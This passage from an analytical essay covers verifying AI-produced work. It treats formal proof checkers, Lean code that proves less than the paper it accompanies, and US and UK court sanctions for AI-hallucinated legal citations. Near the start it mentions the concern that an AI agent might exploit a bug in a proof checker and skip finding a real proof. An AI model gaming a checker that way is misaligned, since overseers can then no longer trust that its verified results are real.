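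The checkers can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including several in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner hasn't seen an agent do so without being asked, but wrote a new checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Using several separately written checkers follows the same logic as using two reviewers, but the checkers are more likely to be independent because they share much less than two language models do.

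The third criterion addresses a more ordinary problem. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. Xena found that for about 38 of 290 theorems, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. But a reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to the paper's title could easily assume that the check covers the claim in the title, much as a service manager might assume that a sign-off covers the Welsh form.

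Software can meet this standard in places. Amazon uses Lean for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's description, engineers write a model of Cedar, prove security properties of the model, and then run it and the production code on the same inputs to check whether they agree. Even here, the proof covers only the model, and the link to the code that customers use depends on testing.

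The payment service could have a formal requirement too, such as "every attempt to collect the same payment uses the same key". A checker would then have rejected revision a70c53 without anyone having to read the retry library. But the agent's change also put customers' names and addresses in the log, and a proof about keys doesn't cover logs. Somebody has to think of each requirement and state it exactly, but in most projects the specification is a paragraph in a ticket or a conversation that nobody wrote down.

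For other work, an exact specification may not be possible. A program could confirm that the books in Deloitte's footnotes exist, but not that the report's account of the welfare system is fair. No one can specify exactly what makes a reply tell a patient everything they need to know, either. In those cases an AI reviewer's approval is an opinion, and a person has to decide how much to rely on it.

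## Do penalties for the signer prevent bad sign-offs?

A signer who relies too heavily on an AI may face a fine or lose a job or a licence, and many organisations hope that this threat will keep signers careful. Court filings are a good test of whether it does, because every filing names its signer, a published rule sets out the signer's duty, and judges impose penalties in public. An opposing lawyer is usually also paid to look for mistakes, a check that few software teams have.

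### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every written motion or similar paper, and people without a lawyer to sign their own. According to the text quoted in an order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), a lawyer who presents a paper certifies that, to the best of their knowledge, its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law". The lawyer must first have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so one who made no inquiry cannot use an honest mistake as a defence.

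The rule doesn't define a reasonable inquiry. The committee that revised it in 1983 suggested considering, among other things, how much time the signer had and whether the signer depended on another lawyer. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, quoted by the legal-data company Vaquill (2026), adds that the amount of checking depends on the AI tool and the task. To check a citation, though, somebody nearly always has to find the decision and read the passage.

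Output from a reputable product still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues on AI tools that look up real legal documents before answering. These tools still hallucinated, inventing or misstating material, at rates of 17% to 33%.

Rule 11 also has a gap, because a signature may cover a conclusion without clearly covering the sources cited for it. The problem arose in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, a 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina. A government lawyer accidentally saved another document over a draft brief, "panicked" and used AI to catch up, according to the lawyer's testimony. The resulting brief contained invented quotations and misdescribed several decisions, but its legal arguments were valid. Because Rule 11 concerns whether arguments have support in the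 law, the judge preferred to use the court's inherent authority, a general power to punish abuse of the judicial process.

The stated purpose of Rule 11 penalties is deterrence. They may be no harsher than needed to deter the signer, and others in a similar position, from repeating the violation. A law firm is normally jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations.

### The cases on record

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count of court cases involving AI-invented material. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which the court discusses AI use in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated content. It also includes some decisions where one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it. It omits fake citations that no court noticed.

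The database had 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), but this is not the number of lawyers courts have punished. When Vaquill analysed the data on 12 October, 1,492 of the 2,184 entries came from the US. Of the US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. At least 313 entries, more than half, recorded neither. Some of those are warnings or orders to explain what happened, and the data may be missing some outcomes.

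At the mild end, AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Other penalties have been heavier:

| Case | Penalty | How the lawyers responded to the error |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | $5,000 | Stood by the invented cases and submitted fake copies of them |
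| *People v. Crabill* (2023) | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served | Blamed a legal intern |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | $2,500 | Did not fully accept responsibility |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from the court | Corrected the brief without disclosing the AI use |
| *Fivehouse* (2026) | Public reprimand, after the Justice Department had reportedly fired the lawyer | Called the errors clerical |
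| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025–26) | $110,204, the largest sum for US lawyers in Vaquill's count | Deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law |

In every case in the table, the lawyers made matters worse after the error came to light. The judges in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* wrote that more candour could have led to lighter sanctions. These penalties are therefore partly for concealment, and a lawyer who admits the error at once can expect a lighter sanction for the same bad sign-off.

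### Three failures, from the court documents

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute, two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the same client. In April 2025 they filed a ten-page brief about documents that State Farm wanted to keep confidential. A lawyer at Ellis George had used AI tools to produce an outline with legal research and sent it to K&L Gates, whose lawyers worked it into the brief. They didn't know that an AI had produced it, and they didn't ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities didn't exist.

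The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle the dispute. Wilner found the citations persuasive and looked them up. One quotation wasn't in the decision cited, and another decision didn't seem to exist. He emailed the lawyers, and within about two hours K&L Gates sent a new version without those two citations but with about half a dozen other AI errors. The covering email said the two references had been "inadvertently included" and didn't mention AI.

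The Ellis George lawyer who had used the AI signed the original brief, according to a copy attached to the order filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. The signer therefore knew where the research came from, while the people who assembled the brief did not. Each firm may have assumed that the other had checked it.

Wilner threw out the briefs, made the two firms pay $31,100, and refused to order the disclosures the client had asked for, even though the client had done nothing wrong. Wilner called the episode a "collective debacle" and did not penalise any of the individual lawyers.

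Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street firm, had far more safeguards, which it described in a letter to the bankruptcy judge in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026). Its lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use AI tools. They are taught to "trust nothing and verify everything" and learn about the consequences of AI errors in earlier cases. The firm's manual requires lawyers to check every AI-generated citation independently, and the firm also has a general citation review.

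Even so, an emergency motion that the firm filed on 9 April 2026 contained AI hallucinations. The firm admitted that its AI policy had not been followed and that its citation review had missed both these errors and others apparently made by people. Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out the problem. The list of corrections covers 21 paragraphs of the motion, although some only fix page numbers.

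Ignorance of the penalties is a poor explanation here, given what the training covers. The partner who signed the letter took responsibility, but the letter doesn't identify who drafted or reviewed the motion, or explain why the review failed. It shows other firms that two layers of checking may both fail, but not how to prevent that.

In the third failure, the errors came from the courts themselves. Neals (2025), a federal judge in New Jersey, explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT to research an opinion issued on 30 June 2025, although the judge had orally banned this. Wingate (2025), a federal judge in Mississippi, explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order issued on 20 July. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the two rulings between them misquoted state law, mentioned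 people who weren't in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants.

Both judges explained that their drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but that an early draft went onto the public record before that review. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors, and the judges withdrew the orders. The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges had signed the rulings. In their letters, neither judge explained how an unreviewed draft reached the public record or who released it.

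Neals has since put the existing ban on AI into writing and strengthened the review process. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and requires staff to attach a printed copy of every cited case. The printouts are the more useful change because they are evidence that somebody at least found the cases. But neither letter describes a new check on posting orders, the step where both judges said the process failed.

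### Would a separate AI certification help?

Some US judges have standing orders, which apply to every case before them, that require lawyers to make a declaration about AI. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas was among the first to add this requirement, in 2023. He required lawyers to certify either that no generative AI would draft any part of their filings, or that a person would check any AI-drafted language against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they had verified every citation.

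The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar certification for filings submitted to it in 2023 but declined to adopt it in 2024. The court gave little reasoning in its notice, but it reminded lawyers that existing rules already required them to check their filings and warned that "I used AI" would not be an excuse.

If the duty already exists, a second declaration may only add another box to tick. It may also be hard to make accurately. In England, a senior prosecutor cited an invented case in the High Court. The *Guardian* understood that the case came from an AI response generated during an internet search, as quoted by the blogger guestposter (2026) in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*. Somebody who thinks they have only used a search engine could sincerely but wrongly declare that they used no AI. Neals also said that common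 research tools now have AI built in and users can't avoid it.

A certification might still have helped in *Lacey*, because K&L Gates's lawyers would have had to ask where the outline came from. It would probably have helped less at Sullivan & Cromwell, whose policy already required the same checks.

US courts have since tried narrower versions. The Fifth Circuit fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* without needing a special AI rule. In *Lnu*, according to Vaquill, the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on the sanctioned firm alone. A 2026 change to one state's court rules, quoted by UNC Law Library, requires filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

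The last wording seems best. It applies whether the error came from an AI, a search engine or a trainee, so nobody has to decide what counts as using AI. It would also cover the invented quotations in *Fivehouse*, which Rule 11 didn't fit well.

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the English High Court also relied on existing duties. It warned that lawyers who cite fake cases could face contempt proceedings or, in the most serious instances, referral to the police. It also told heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical steps to prevent such citations.

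Problems have continued since. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism of at least 25 court cases affected in 2026. In one, a police officer asked Copilot for a victim's statement that would "achieve the highest sentence", which a certification about citations would not have caught.

### Do rising case counts show that penalties fail?

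After *Mata* in 2023, the software developer Simon Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. By Vaquill's count, US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by 12 October. This rise might seem to show that penalties don't work.

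The number of recorded cases depends on three things, however:

recorded cases = filings drafted with AI × share containing invented material × share of those that a court catches

Penalties are meant to reduce the second. The total can rise even if they succeed, as in this invented example:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Share containing invented material | 2% | 1% |
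| Share of those that a court catches | 5% | 15% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 600 |

Lawyers here are twice as careful in the second year, yet the database grows six times as fast.

AI use has risen. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has probably risen too. Hicks describes free tools for checking citations, and Barago (*Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, 2026) urges lawyers to vet their opponents' filings as well as their own. Penalties may also increase the number of errors found, since the chance to embarrass an opponent gives lawyers a reason to look.

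Robert reports that cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. This decline doesn't settle whether penalties prevent bad sign-offs either. Charlotin attributes it mainly to better AI models and tools, not fear of sanctions.

Delayed recording may also explain part of the fall. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and Robert's article on 23 November. At most 117 of those can be from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 must be older decisions that Charlotin added late. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

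Errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. Anyone can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but they have to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false legal claims in the brief.

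Only lawyers can lose a licence, but comparing them with people who represent themselves doesn't show whether that threat prevents bad sign-offs. In the UK collection kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents involved people representing themselves and 18% involved lawyers. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that these shares don't establish error rates, because nobody knows how many filings each group drafted with AI. Even if lawyers had a lower error rate, the reason could be that they know how to look up a case, not that they fear punishment.

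Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* puts the recorded cases at about one for every 41,000 US cases filed since the start of 2023, but notes that this leaves out errors nobody caught. A court could estimate the error rate much better by checking every citation in a random sample of filings every few months. It could then compare the rate before and after a change in penalties, without depending on opponents to notice errors.

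A rough calculation suggests that fines alone are a weak deterrent. Checking a brief might take two hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, or $600. If 10% of unchecked AI-drafted briefs contain an invented citation, courts catch half of these, and the fine is always $3,000, then skipping the check costs an average of $150 per brief in fines. The fine would have to be $12,000 to match the cost of checking.

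All of these numbers except the median fine are guesses. The calculation also leaves out the damage to a lawyer's reputation, which may matter more than the money, and the fact that the client may be paying for those two hours. Still, on these numbers, making checks cheaper could achieve more than raising fines. If software cut the check to 15 minutes, it would cost $75, and even the existing fines would make it worthwhile. However, software that only confirms that cases exist would miss subtler errors.

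### Who should answer for the error?

Critics of individual liability argue that punishing the last signer hides faults in the process. Because of automation bias, some signers will probably miss errors however much they fear the consequences, and a signer may not have been told that an AI was involved. Adding signers doesn't necessarily help. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found eight faulty citations in a motion that two lawyers had signed.

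Blaming one person can also end an inquiry early. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* reports that the law firm Buchalter avoided formal sanctions after one of its attorneys took responsibility and the firm promised to educate its staff. That may have been fair, but the attorney's confession doesn't explain why nobody else at the firm caught the errors.

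The argument for penalties is that nobody will have a strong reason to check the work unless someone must answer for it. The judge in *Fivehouse* reasoned that excusing lawyers who fail to verify AI output would encourage irresponsible use and leave courts without an effective way to police it. The Linux kernel's developers make the human submitter fully responsible for similar reasons. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, applied the same standard to the two judges. He argued that blaming an intern or a clerk helps to explain what happened, but "it ultimately doesn't matter".

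Grassley is right that the judges remain responsible for their orders, but how the error happened matters a great deal for preventing the next one. Holding the signer responsible also doesn't require penalizing only the signer. In *Lacey*, the firms paid and the individual lawyers did not. That puts pressure on the people who can buy citation software, set deadlines that leave time for checking, and require colleagues to disclose AI use when they pass on a draft, all of which are largely outside a junior lawyer's control.

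If penalties fall only on the firm, a lawyer may keep skipping the check. It seems sensible to penalise individuals for what they control, such as skipping a required check, falsely claiming to have done one, or hiding an error. A lawyer who opened every case but misread one deserves milder treatment, provided there is a record of the check.

Courts already offer leniency for candour, and they could require a firm seeking a lighter penalty to file an account of who drafted the document, who checked it, what each of them knew about the AI, and which step failed. Sullivan & Cromwell's letter was prompt and apologetic, but it included almost none of this information.
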